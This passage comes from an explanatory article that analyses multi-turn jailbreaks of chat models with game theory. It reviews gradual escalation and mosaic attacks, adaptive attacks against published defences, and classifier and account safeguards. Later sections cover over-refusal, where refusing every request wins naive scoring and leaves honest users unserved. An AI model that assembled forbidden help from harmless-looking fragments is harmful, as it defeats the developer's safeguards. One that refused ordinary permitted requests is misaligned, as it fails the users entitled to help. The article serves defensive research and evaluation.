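# Multi-turn jailbreaking as a repeated game between an adaptive attacker and a defender

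## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and why treat it as a game?

In a multi-turn jailbreak, a person tries to get forbidden help from an AI language model over several messages, adjusting each one to the replies so far. Language models are the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that run these services forbid uses such as getting help with weapons, cyberattacks or fraud, and they build safeguards to refuse these requests. Some people look for ways around the safeguards, the companies fix the gaps, and the search starts again. Researchers have begun to analyse this contest with game theory, the branch of mathematics about decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

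In this contest, the defender is the company and its automated safeguards, and the attacker is anyone who wants the forbidden help. A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. A session is one conversation, from its first turn until it ends or the defender blocks it, and its history is everything both sides have written so far.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, which doesn't teach it to refuse requests reliably, so they teach refusal in a further round of training. The older aim of this training was for the model to judge whether the user meant harm and answer or refuse accordingly. This works badly when the same question could come from a student or a poisoner. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead based the training on the safety of the model's answer, so that the model can explain a sensitive topic in general terms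 and leave out the details that would let someone act on it.

Training leaves gaps, so developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and can stop an answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. That version judged requests and replies separately. Its successor runs a check that takes little computing power on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which judges the request and reply together. In a month of real traffic, the new version refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, made 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk weakness. A system can also respond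 to a classifier's alarm without refusing. When a classifier flags a biology question to the model Claude Fable 5, the system hands the question to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI also has rules for accounts. According to its developer guide *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets a warning, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that human reviewers assess flagged conversations and can ban the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that accounts the company rates as higher-risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

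Together, these measures make up the defender's refusal policy, its rule for when to answer, refuse, redirect or block, given what it can see. A stricter policy also refuses more requests from honest users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. A defender's benign refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests it refuses.

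Anthropic defines a jailbreak as a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from a related attack called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user acts against the intent of the model's developer, while in a prompt injection an outsider acts against the user, for instance by planting instructions in a document that the model will read.

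Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals an attacker achieves within a stated attack budget. The budget limits resources such as turns, attempts, accounts, time or money.

### Gradual escalation and harmless-looking parts

Multi-turn attacks follow two main patterns. In gradual escalation, the conversation starts with something innocent and each request goes a little further than the last. In the other, the attacker splits a harmful goal into parts that look harmless, gets an answer to each, and combines the answers. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, call this a mosaic attack and define it as a conversation in which every turn passes a harm test for single turns, but the conversation as a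 whole fails a separate harm test for complete conversations.

Escalation usually ends in a request that is itself suspicious, so a safeguard that reads only the latest message has a chance of catching it. The same safeguard has nothing to detect in a mosaic, because every fragment could have come from an honest user whom it would have been right to answer. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in its account of community safety, which says that one message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, does not. Anthropic found a similar problem within single exchanges, when its first classifiers proved vulnerable to attacks that break harmful information into innocent-looking segments.

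### How much extra turns add

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,389 attack dialogues of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They trained three open models to write attack dialogues, tried the dialogues on several other models, and kept those that succeeded at least 75% of the time across models and judges. They then trained the three models again on these dialogues and repeated the cycle.

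To compare short and long attacks, they took 50 new harmful requests from another collection. They sent each request to three small open models as a single message, then had their trained writers turn the same requests into dialogues of two to six turns and of seven to ten turns. They tried each attack once.

| Target model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
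| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Averaged over the three models, success rises from 10% to about 17% with a few extra turns, then roughly levels off. The gain is real but modest, and the sample is small, since 8% of 50 requests is four requests. The single messages were also plain requests, while the dialogues came from models trained to attack, so some of the gain may come from better writing rather than the extra turns.

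Song and colleagues also report a much larger gain, up to 44.8% at six turns, this time over single messages written by a separate attack generator. That figure is biased upward because it comes from the five categories of harm where single messages had done worst, and because the six-turn dialogues had already been selected for success.

Measured success also depends on the judge, the AI model that decides whether each reply is harmful, because there are too many replies to read by hand. On the DeepSeek model, one judge scored the benchmark's dialogues at 83.3% success and another scored them at 26.6%. When people checked a sample, they found that the first judge had marked 60% of DeepSeek's harmless replies as harmful, and that the second agreed with the human verdict only 13.4% of the time. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that varies one part of an attack at a time while holding turns,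 retries and judging criteria fixed, also found that measured success shifts substantially with the judge. A multi-turn attack that looks stronger than others may only have had more retries or a more lenient judge.

### Turns, new sessions, new accounts

An attacker can try again in three ways: take another turn in the same session, start over in a new session, or come back with a new account or to a new version of the model. What each side carries over differs among the three, though people often lump them together.

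Within a session, the attacker keeps the whole history and can build on any help he has already received. The defender has the same history, but its safeguards may not use it. A stateless defender judges each message without a record of earlier ones, while a stateful defender keeps and uses that record. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's newer system, judge a reply in the context of the full conversation.

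In a new session, the model no longer has the earlier conversation. The attacker loses that conversation too, but he keeps the text he obtained and what he learned about where the refusals begin. The defender keeps nothing unless it stores records by account. Retrying in new sessions can by itself raise the attacker's success rate considerably. When Song and colleagues ran their fixed dialogues up to ten times instead of once, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 68.2% to 93.8%, by the more generous judge. If every dialogue had the same 68.2% chance on each independent try, ten tries would succeed more than 99.99% of the time. The observed rate is lower because some dialogues hardly ever work, however often they are repeated, so an attacker using one of those does better to change it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, asks researchers to state both the maximum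 number of turns and whether the conversation resets between trials, and it declines to compare published success rates because studies differ on such points.

An attacker who opens a new account still knows everything he learned on the old one, but the new account has no record of his past behavior. The defender can use the old record against him only if it can link the two accounts. OpenAI tells developers that blocking a user is effective only if they can stop that user from opening another account.

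An attacker's knowledge can become outdated when the defender releases a new model version, while the defender keeps a collection of old attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra, released that September. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Defenders can also make repairs between versions. After Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Attackers meanwhile move on to other techniques. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies reported that the time needed to break some models had grown from ten minutes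 to seven hours over six months, but that testers had still broken every system they tried.

### A game with two choices on each side

A small example with invented percentages introduces the vocabulary of game theory. Suppose the defender can run only one extra check per session, either for conversations that grow steadily more harmful or for harmless-looking parts that add up to something harmful. The attacker can either escalate gradually or split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, and the table gives the attacker's chance of success for each pair of choices.

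| | Attacker escalates | Attacker splits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks for escalation | 10% | 50% |
| Defender checks for parts | 40% | 20% |

The defender and the attacker are the players. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do, here simply a row or a column, and a payoff is what a player gets from the outcome. The attacker wants the percentage high and the defender wants it low by exactly as much, which makes this a zero-sum game: one player's gain is the other's loss. (Honest users, whom any check can inconvenience, do not appear in the table.)

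A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. If the defender checks for escalation, the attacker's best response is to split. If the attacker splits, the defender's best response is to check for parts. The attacker should then escalate, and the defender should go back to checking for escalation. No cell of the table is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. This game has a Nash equilibrium only if the players can use mixed strategies, in which they choose among actions with set probabilities.

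If the defender checks for escalation in a random third of sessions and for parts in the rest, an attacker who escalates succeeds with probability ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 40% = 30%, and one who splits succeeds with probability ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20% = 30%. If the attacker chooses between the two methods with equal probability, his success rate is also 30% whichever check the defender runs, because ½ × 10% + ½ × 50% = 30% and ½ × 40% + ½ × 20% = 30%. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone. This 30% is the value of the game, the result each side can guarantee by playing its best strategy. La Malfa and colleagues prove that their far larger game, with many turns and a hidden goal, also has a value and an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

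Attackers and defenders meet more than once, and each can use what happened last time. Game theorists call an interaction a repeated game when the same players face the same choices in every round. Which of the three ways the attacker comes back determines what carries over from one round to the next.

### What a fixed test set misses

Most tests of safeguards use a fixed list of attack prompts. Suppose a tester in the invented example uses a list made up entirely of escalating dialogues. These attacks succeed 10% of the time against the check for escalation and 40% of the time against the check for parts, so the tester recommends the check for escalation. Attackers notice, switch to splitting, and succeed half the time. Against the check for parts, they would have succeeded at most 40% of the time, so the tester has recommended the worse policy. Adding ten thousand more escalating dialogues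 to the list would not help. A list with equal shares of both patterns would do little better, because attacks would succeed 30% of the time against each check, giving the tester no basis for choosing between them. Fixed lists fail here because an adaptive attacker chooses each move based on the defence and its earlier replies, so the attacks change when the policy does.

The *MultiBreak* dialogues share this limit. Song and colleagues wrote every message before the target model replied to the first, so their figures measure the effect of longer conversations but not the added effect of adjusting to the model's replies.

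Nasr and colleagues showed how large the gap can get by tailoring an attack to each of 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the prompt-injection defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks and more than 95% of the tailored ones. Against one jailbreak defence, two automated methods reached success rates of 96% and 98%. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so these rates are little guide to what a casual attacker could do in an hour. But they show that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks doesn't mean the risk is low.

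In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) model a session as a series of exchanges, each of which gives the attacker feedback for the next. They model attackers separately from honest users and make the probability distribution of attacker sessions depend on the defence, so changing the defence changes the population of attacks. To sample from this distribution, they ran a public game in which players tried to get a guarded model to reveal a password. They collected 279,000 attacks from players who could read each reply before writing the next message.

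## How is the contest written down as a game?

The game with two checks and two attacks ended after one choice on each side. A real contest runs over many messages and often many sessions, so modeling it requires specifying what counts as a round, what carries over to the next round, and when the players receive their payoffs. Game theory's standard model for recurring contests is the repeated game, which jailbreaking fits only partly.

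### A strictly repeated game

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) gives the usual definition of a repeated game. The players play a single game, called the stage game, n times. In each round they choose their actions simultaneously and then learn what everyone chose. A player's overall payoff is the average of their payoffs from the n rounds, which for a fixed n ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. Strategies can depend on the history, so a player can punish another for an earlier move, but the players, available actions and payoff rules stay the same in every round.

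A jailbreaking conversation differs from a standard repeated game in three ways. The players move in turn, since the defender sees each message before replying. The history also changes what a message can achieve. In a mosaic attack, the same harmless-looking question helps the attacker little at the start and a great deal once he has the other parts. Finally, the attacker usually benefits from success only once. Someone who wants one working exploit gains nothing from getting it again, so Pfister and colleagues model an attacker who sends messages until one gets through and then stops.

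Having a single prize greatly changes the value of repeated sessions. Suppose the attacker plays ten fresh sessions of the invented two-by-two game, where best play gives him a 30% chance of success. Assume also that the defender chooses its check afresh each time and that the attacker learns nothing between sessions. If every success counted separately, he would expect three successes, and ten sessions would be worth ten times as much as one. If he needs only one success, his chance of getting it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

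Both sides should still play each session as before. If the attacker has a chance V of succeeding in later sessions, a session with success chance p gives him an overall chance of p + (1 − p)V. This grows with p, so the attacker still tries to maximize p and the defender to minimize it. But a defence that limits attackers to a 30% chance of success per session offers little protection against someone who can come back nine times.

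Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2022) contrast repeated games with the games they study in *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games*. In a repeated game, a high payoff in one round can compensate for a low one in another. In their games, players receive a payoff only at the end, for the whole course of play, so no later round can make up for a bad outcome. Similarly, if a chat model gives away a dangerous recipe on turn four, refusing for the next thirty turns doesn't undo the damage.

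### Turns form a tree, and sessions come closer to repetition

A session is therefore better written as an extensive-form game, which is a tree. Each point where someone has to move is a node, each possible move is a branch, and the payoffs are at the ends of the tree. Because the tree keeps the entire history, it quickly becomes enormous. A stochastic game is more compact because it replaces the history with a state, such as "the attacker has two of the five parts". *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* traces this kind of game back to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The current state and the players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. A repeated game is the special case with only one state.

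Attempts in fresh sessions come closer to true repetition. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) describes a game in which each round is itself a stochastic game of many steps. Every round begins in the same starting state, and a player's payoff for the round is what they collected before it ended. This suits an attacker who keeps opening new conversations, because the model begins each one with an empty history.

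The fit is still imperfect, because the attacker remembers his earlier sessions and the safeguards may have changed since. An attacker with a long list of unrelated goals, such as someone who sells forbidden answers, comes closest to strict repetition, because his successes add up.

### The folk theorem, and why it adds nothing to a zero-sum game

The best-known result about repeated games is the folk theorem. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) gives the original version, which states that every feasible and individually rational payoff combination can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players discount the future little enough. A combination is feasible if the players can reach it by averaging over outcomes of the stage game. It is individually rational if each player gets at least his minmax payoff, the lowest payoff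 the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can.

The theorem relies on players threatening to punish defection, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Both defect if they play only once, but if they play forever, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it permanently after a single defection. A defector then gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. If a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, the later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) now, which at least equals the gain when δ is at least ½.

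Repeating a zero-sum game doesn't let the players use threats to sustain new payoffs. Let v be the game's value to the attacker. The defender can hold the attacker to v, and the attacker can hold the defender to −v. Because the payoffs sum to zero, any outcome that gives the attacker more than v gives the defender less than −v, which the defender can refuse to accept. The only individually rational combination is therefore v for the attacker and −v for the defender, as in a single round. Stronger versions of the folk theorem don't change this. The version in *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), which requires threats to be worth carrying out when the time comes, covers combinations that give every player strictly more than his minmax payoff, and a zero-sum game has no such combinations.

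Hubáček and colleagues prove a sharper result for games with a fixed number of rounds. In any Nash equilibrium of a repeated zero-sum game, the players play an equilibrium of the stage game after every history that can actually occur. Suppose instead that after some such history a player could do better in the current round by deviating, and take the last such history. He could deviate, then play the strategy that guarantees him the value of the stage game in each later round. He would have got only that value in those rounds anyway, so he keeps his gain, and the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

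In a strictly repeated zero-sum game, the defender therefore can't reward the attacker for restraint or deter him with threats about later rounds. Remembering earlier turns or growing stricter can help the defender only if the contest departs from this model, either because its history changes the stakes, because some information is hidden, or because the payoffs are not exactly opposed.

### When attacks cost the attacker something

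If attacking takes the attacker time or money, the payoffs are no longer exactly opposed, because his expenses don't benefit the defender. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful attack gives the attacker 10 and the defender −10, and that each attempt lowers the attacker's payoff by 2. He can also choose not to attack, which gives both sides 0. The chances of success are those in the two-by-two table. When both sides play their best in a single round, an attack succeeds 30% of the time, so the attacker's average payoff is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 and the defender's is −3.

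Suppose the attacker attacks only every second round, splitting his request, and the defender deliberately runs the wrong check so that each attack succeeds. The attacker gets 5 − 2 = 3 from each attack, or 1.5 a round on average, and the defender averages −2.5. Both do better than in ordinary play, because they share what the attacker saves by attacking less. If both are patient enough, the threat of returning to ordinary play keeps them to the arrangement. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* reports a version of the folk theorem that covers such cases, in which both players prefer the new payoffs to those of a stage-game equilibrium.

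A company is unlikely to strike this bargain, because it would have to recognise the same attacker from round to round, both sides would have to see what the other had done, and other attackers would benefit from the weakened check. Making attacks more burdensome is more practical. If the burden subtracts more than 3 from the attacker's payoff in this example, an attacker who faces the defender's best mix of checks loses on average and stays away.

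Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when deterrence of this sort succeeds. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, meaning that it fixes the strategy before the other player moves and doesn't change it later. The follower observes the strategy and chooses his best response. Here the defender leads by buying two capabilities, a rate m at which it discovers vulnerabilities itself and a rate μ at which it repairs them after a break-in. The attacker then chooses an amount of search effort a, at a cost of c per unit, and finds a vulnerability at rate ra. He wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), and then enjoys a benefit of v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average. His expected payoff is

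(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The attacker's best choice is to make no effort exactly when mμ ≥ vr/c. The defender can reach this threshold through faster discovery, faster repair or both. Doubling the attacker's costs halves the threshold, but if attacks cost almost nothing, it is too high to reach. Below the threshold, an attacker who chooses his effort optimally succeeds with probability 1 − √(mμc/vr). If mμ is a quarter of the threshold, for example, he has a 50% chance of breaking in.

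Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. With the repair rate fixed and a loss of L per unit of time, Majumdar and Chavan find that a defender who doesn't already deter attacks should buy full deterrence only if one more unit of discovery costs at most Lc/(2vr). At higher prices the defender should leave some attacks worthwhile, and at still higher prices it should buy no more discovery. Their model suits a jailbreak technique that works until the company patches it. It suits stolen information less well, because the attacker keeps the information after the repair.

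### Three models of the conversation itself

Majumdar and Chavan model what a company buys before anyone attacks, while other researchers model the exchange of messages. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) uses a game tree in which nothing is hidden. La Malfa and colleagues hide the user's goal from the defender. Pfister and colleagues' Dynamic Security-Utility Threat Model (D-SEC) treats attackers and honest users as two populations.

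| | Han and Zhu | La Malfa and colleagues | Pfister and colleagues (D-SEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Attacker and defender | Attacker and defender, with a malicious or benign goal behind the messages | Developer, attackers and honest users |
| Order of moves | After an opening message, the defender replies and the attacker follows up, round after round | In each of N turns, a message and then a reply | The developer sets up a defence, then sessions take place under it |
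| Information | Both sides see the whole history | The attacker knows the goal and the history; the defender doesn't know the goal and may see all, part or a summary of the history | Attackers and users get feedback after each message |
| Payoffs | Jailbreak: attacker +1, defender −1. Safe or Blocked: 0 for both | Harmful transcript: attacker +1, defender −1. Otherwise 0 for both. Helpfulness to benign users has a separate score from 0 to 1 | The developer maximises a weighted sum of security and usefulness; attackers have no explicit payoff |

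### A polite redirection that prolongs the game

Han and Zhu illustrate their game with a small tree. If the opening message is an ordinary question, the model answers it, the outcome is Safe and both players get 0. If it is a disguised harmful request, the defender has three options. Accepting results in a jailbreak, worth +1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender. Rejecting ends the game as Blocked, with 0 for both. Redirecting, which means declining politely and offering something safer, avoids harm for now but lets the attacker write a follow-up that builds on the redirection. If the defender accepts the follow-up, the jailbreak happens one round later.

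Backward induction solves such trees by starting at the final decisions and working towards the beginning. At the last node, the defender gets −1 for accepting the follow-up and 0 for refusing it, so it refuses. Redirecting one step earlier is therefore also worth 0, the same as an immediate rejection, provided the defender never makes mistakes.

Han and Zhu nevertheless use the example to warn that a redirection can improve the attacker's prospects. The warning is sound for real models, but it depends on the chance of a later mistake, which their payoffs and assumption of perfect players leave out. Suppose the defender wrongly accepts each follow-up with probability 5%, independently of the others, and otherwise redirects. One follow-up then lowers the defender's expected payoff by 0.05. An attacker who can send ten follow-ups succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, whereas a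 rejection at the start would have kept that probability at 0.

By this calculation the defender should never redirect, since its payoff is the same for Safe and Blocked. Redirecting is worth the risk only if a helpful reply has value of its own, and in this model it has none.

The tree of all possible conversations is far too large to solve, so Han and Zhu define a weaker condition they can check near the current conversation. They average the success of alternative messages the attacker could send instead of the current one. The position is a local ε-equilibrium if this average exceeds the success of the current message by no more than a small margin ε. They call a position fragile when the current message fails but many of the alternatives would succeed.

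An average is a lenient standard, because a best response is the attacker's single best message. If one neighbour in a hundred succeeds, the average is 1%, but an attacker who tries all hundred finds the one that works.

### Committing to a reply or to a policy

Han and Zhu call the defender the leader of a Stackelberg game, but in their definition the defender commits to only one reply per round. It picks the best reply given how the attacker will respond, sees the response, and picks again. *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022) calls this a local or feedback solution, as opposed to a global one, in which the leader announces a policy for the entire game before play starts. *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games* (2012) describes the leader in the feedback version as having "only stagewise advantage" over the follower.

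The feedback solution has the advantage of being time-consistent, so the leader never reaches a point where it would rather abandon its plan. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) notes that backward induction produces this solution when the game has a fixed end. But it leaves out much of what a company can do. A company trains its model, sets its classifiers' thresholds and writes its rules for closing accounts before the conversation begins. It can commit to ending every session after a certain alarm, even when continuing would look better at that moment.

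The two kinds of leadership give the same result with the payoffs in Han and Zhu's model. The game is zero-sum and nothing is hidden, so a defender who commits to a whole policy can guarantee exactly what backward induction gives it. The results can differ if the players' interests are not exactly opposed, for example because attacks are costly or refusals annoy customers.

### Hidden goals and harm spread over a conversation

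In the game that La Malfa and colleagues define, each session has a type, which is the user's goal and is hidden from the defender. Malicious and benign types may send the same messages. The session lasts a fixed number of turns, and messages and replies come from finite lists, with "refuse" among the replies. Depending on the version of the game, the defender sees only the latest message, the latest message plus a running summary, or the full history. The researchers use these versions to prove what a defender can and can't achieve with each amount of memory.

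Whether a session was harmful depends on the complete transcript and the goal behind it. This lets the model capture mosaics. It also means the payoff comes at the end of play, whereas a repeated game has a payoff in every round.

The researchers assign no probabilities to the types and let the attacker choose the worst malicious goal, so a safe defender has to withstand all of them. An alternative version draws the type at random from a known distribution. A defender who never fails against any malicious goal also never fails under any such distribution. A low average failure rate under one distribution is a weaker guarantee, because a defender might do well on common goals and badly on a rare one. The worst-case version suits a company that has no reliable estimate of what attackers want, but it is harsh, since a single overlooked goal counts as much as a gap that thousands of people use.

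An appendix extends the model to teams. Attackers who share a goal, a history and a source of random numbers can do exactly what a single attacker could do by sending all their messages as one bundle. Attackers who can't coordinate are weaker, so a defence that is safe against the single attacker is also safe against them. The proof assumes a common history and one defender answering the whole bundle, so it covers a team in one shared conversation but doesn't by itself cover a person who spreads messages over several accounts that the company can't link.

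In this game's equilibrium, the defender randomizes by drawing a complete plan before the session, instead of drawing each reply separately. The two methods are equivalent if the defender remembers everything, but a forgetful defender may lose options by randomizing turn by turn, because it can't coordinate later draws with earlier ones.

### Sessions drawn from a population

In D-SEC, Pfister and colleagues build the attackers' adaptation into the probability distribution of their sessions, instead of including a strategic attacker like those in the other two models. The model therefore needs no assumptions about what attackers want or how well they reason. Honest users' sessions have their own distribution, which also depends on the defence.

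In its basic form, the model reduces a session to two numbers: how many requests it contained, and whether the defence blocked it. An attacker's session counts as blocked if none of his attacks got through, and a user's session counts as blocked if the defence stopped even one request. Security, Q, is the share of attackers' sessions that end without a success. Usefulness, R, is the share of users' sessions that finish without a block. The developer chooses the defence that maximises

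(1 − λ)Q + λR,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on usefulness.

The advantage is that a developer can estimate both shares from data. For security, the researchers used the attacks from their password game. For usefulness, they sampled 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public dataset and wrote 60 harmless ones that were likely to set off the defences by mistake. But the recorded attacks were aimed at one particular defence, so a different defence needs new recordings. The security estimate also depends on who happened to attack. A defence that stopped 95% of the recorded attackers may still fall to anyone as skilled as the other 5%, and it would count as a failure in the game with hidden goals.

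The models also differ in how they treat mosaic attacks, in which an attacker asks, say, five harmless-looking questions and combines the answers into something dangerous. La Malfa and colleagues define such a transcript as harmful. In Han and Zhu's model, the outcome formally depends on the whole history, so the attack could count as a jailbreak, but their search procedure labels each response as it arrives and would probably record five safe exchanges. In D-SEC's basic form, the attacker stops as soon as one attack gets past the defence, so success is tied to a single message. A developer would have to redefine success over the whole session for the model to count a mosaic attack.

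## Why does refusing everything win the game, and how do honest users change it?

In the invented game with two checks and two attacks, the attacker could count on a 30% chance of success because the defender had only its two checks. If the defender can also refuse every request, the attacker's chance drops to zero whatever he does, so the defender should always refuse. Any company could make its chat model refuse every request too, and a game that scores only attacks has no penalty for doing so.

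### Why refusal is optimal

La Malfa and colleagues prove that refusing everything wins their game with a hidden goal. They assume that a conversation in which the model refuses every message is never harmful, which they call refusal safety. The assumption is mild, since a model that only refuses gives the attacker no pieces to combine into something harmful.

In this game, the defender gets −1 if the conversation turns out harmful and 0 otherwise. By refusal safety, a defender that always refuses gets 0 against every attacker. This is the highest possible payoff, so always refusing is optimal and the value of the game is 0. The attacker also gets 0 against this defender whatever he sends, so all his strategies are best responses. Always refusing therefore forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker strategy.

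The proof allows other optimal policies. A defender that helped every honest user and never failed would also get a payoff of 0, the same as one that helps nobody. But a useful policy that fails even occasionally against the best attacker, as every real system so far does, has a negative payoff, so refusing everything beats it.

In Han and Zhu's game, too, Safe and Blocked are both worth 0 to the defender, so it loses nothing by rejecting the opening message, even if it is a request for a fun fact. Han and Zhu take the small number of blocks their defence made in experiments as a sign that it leaves ordinary use alone. But all the test messages came from a program searching for jailbreaks, so the experiments don't show how the defence treats honest users.

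The problem also arises when some developers train models through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model learn by competing. If every request in training is harmful, the defending model can win by learning to refuse everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) therefore mixes in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and has the attacking model rewrite them to look more suspicious. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also instructs its attacking model to provoke refusals of harmless requests. Even with such precautions, the defenders that La Malfa and colleagues trained generally refused more harmless requests than before.

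### Requiring zero failures, then maximizing help

La Malfa and colleagues propose making safety a condition and helpfulness the goal. Only policies that never fail against any attacker qualify. Among these, the defender chooses the one that does most for the honest user it serves worst:

maximize, over policies with zero failures, the minimum over honest goals of E[B],

where E[B] is the expected helpfulness to a user with that goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusing everything still qualifies but scores 0, so it loses to any qualifying policy that gives every honest user some help.

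Whether such a policy exists depends on how well attackers can imitate honest users. Suppose an attacker can reproduce an honest user's conversation word for word, up to and including a question whose answer completes something harmful. If the defender answers that question with probability p, the attacker succeeds with probability at least p. Zero failures therefore requires p = 0, so the honest user doesn't get the answer either. If even one kind of honest user can't be helped without it, the minimum is 0 under every qualifying policy, and refusing everything is again as good as any. La Malfa and colleagues rule this out by assuming that whenever an honest user needs an answer, giving it is safe at that point in the conversation. That is a strong assumption in medicine or computer security, where the same facts serve both honest and harmful purposes.

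A defender that doesn't know what is dangerous has to refuse even more. La Malfa and colleagues consider a case in which one unknown combination of k topics, out of n, is harmful. The defender learns from q example conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe to answer and each covering at most s topics. Suppose it must refuse the harmful combination with probability at least 1 − η. Then, averaged over which combination is the harmful one, the share of combinations it refuses needlessly is at least

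1 − η − (2qκ + 1)/K,

where K is the number of possible combinations of k topics and κ is the number that fit into one example. To take invented numbers, let there be 20 topics, a harmful combination of five, and examples that cover five topics each. Then K = 15,504 and κ = 1. After 1,000 examples, a defender that must catch the harmful combination 99% of the time needlessly refuses at least 86% of all combinations.

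The result depends heavily on how much each example reveals. If examples could cover 19 topics, the defender could leave out one topic at a time. If a conversation becomes safe without a topic, that topic belongs to the harmful combination, so 20 examples would be enough to identify the combination.

### Weighing security against usefulness

Pfister and colleagues drop the demand for zero failures. Their score, V = (1 − λ)Q + λR, weighs the share of attackers stopped, Q, against the share of honest sessions left unblocked, R. Refusing everything gives Q = 1 and R = 0, so V = 1 − λ. It beats another policy only if

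λ < (1 − Q)/(1 − Q + R).

For a defence that stops 95% of attackers and lets 90% of honest sessions finish, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. A developer who gives usefulness more weight than that should prefer the defence to refusing everything.

λ is hard to choose. Q and R are shares within separate groups, so neither changes if attackers become ten times as common or ten times as dangerous. λ therefore has to reflect how common and how dangerous attackers are, but the formula doesn't specify how.

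### Estimating the chance of malice

A third approach starts from a prior, the probability that a user is malicious before the defender sees any evidence. La Malfa and colleagues mention a version of their game with such a prior, but it still scores only attacks. Adding a benefit for honest users leads to a simple rule.

Let p be the probability that the person making a request is malicious, given what the defender knows. Answering an honest user is worth b, helping an attacker costs h, and refusing is worth 0. The expected payoff from answering is

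(1 − p)b − ph.

The defender should refuse when this is negative, which means ph > (1 − p)b, or

p > b/(b + h).

Suppose the harm from helping one attacker is 1,000 times the benefit of answering one honest user, so h = 1000b. The threshold is then 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. If 0.05% of the people asking are malicious, the defender should answer, with an expected payoff of 0.9995b − 0.0005 × 1000b, or about 0.5b per request.

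That margin is small. If an attacker is a little over twice as likely as an honest user to make a request, p passes the threshold and the defender should refuse. Yet at the threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 people making the request are honest. The rule gives one attacker as much weight as a thousand honest users, so even when a policy follows it exactly, almost everyone it refuses can still be honest. In a conversation, p also changes as messages arrive.

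The prior also supplies the missing weight in Pfister and colleagues' score. If a share π of sessions is malicious, and b and h now apply to whole sessions, the average payoff per session is (1 − π)bR − πh(1 − Q). This ranks policies exactly as V does when

λ = (1 − π)b / ((1 − π)b + πh).

With π = 0.05% and h = 1000b, λ is about 0.67. A developer who picks λ = 0.5 because it sounds balanced is therefore making an assumption about how common and how harmful attackers are, perhaps without realising it.

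The defence that stops 95% of attackers and lets 90% of honest sessions finish can be judged very differently under the three approaches.

| Approach | What the developer must supply | Is the defence better than refusing everything? |
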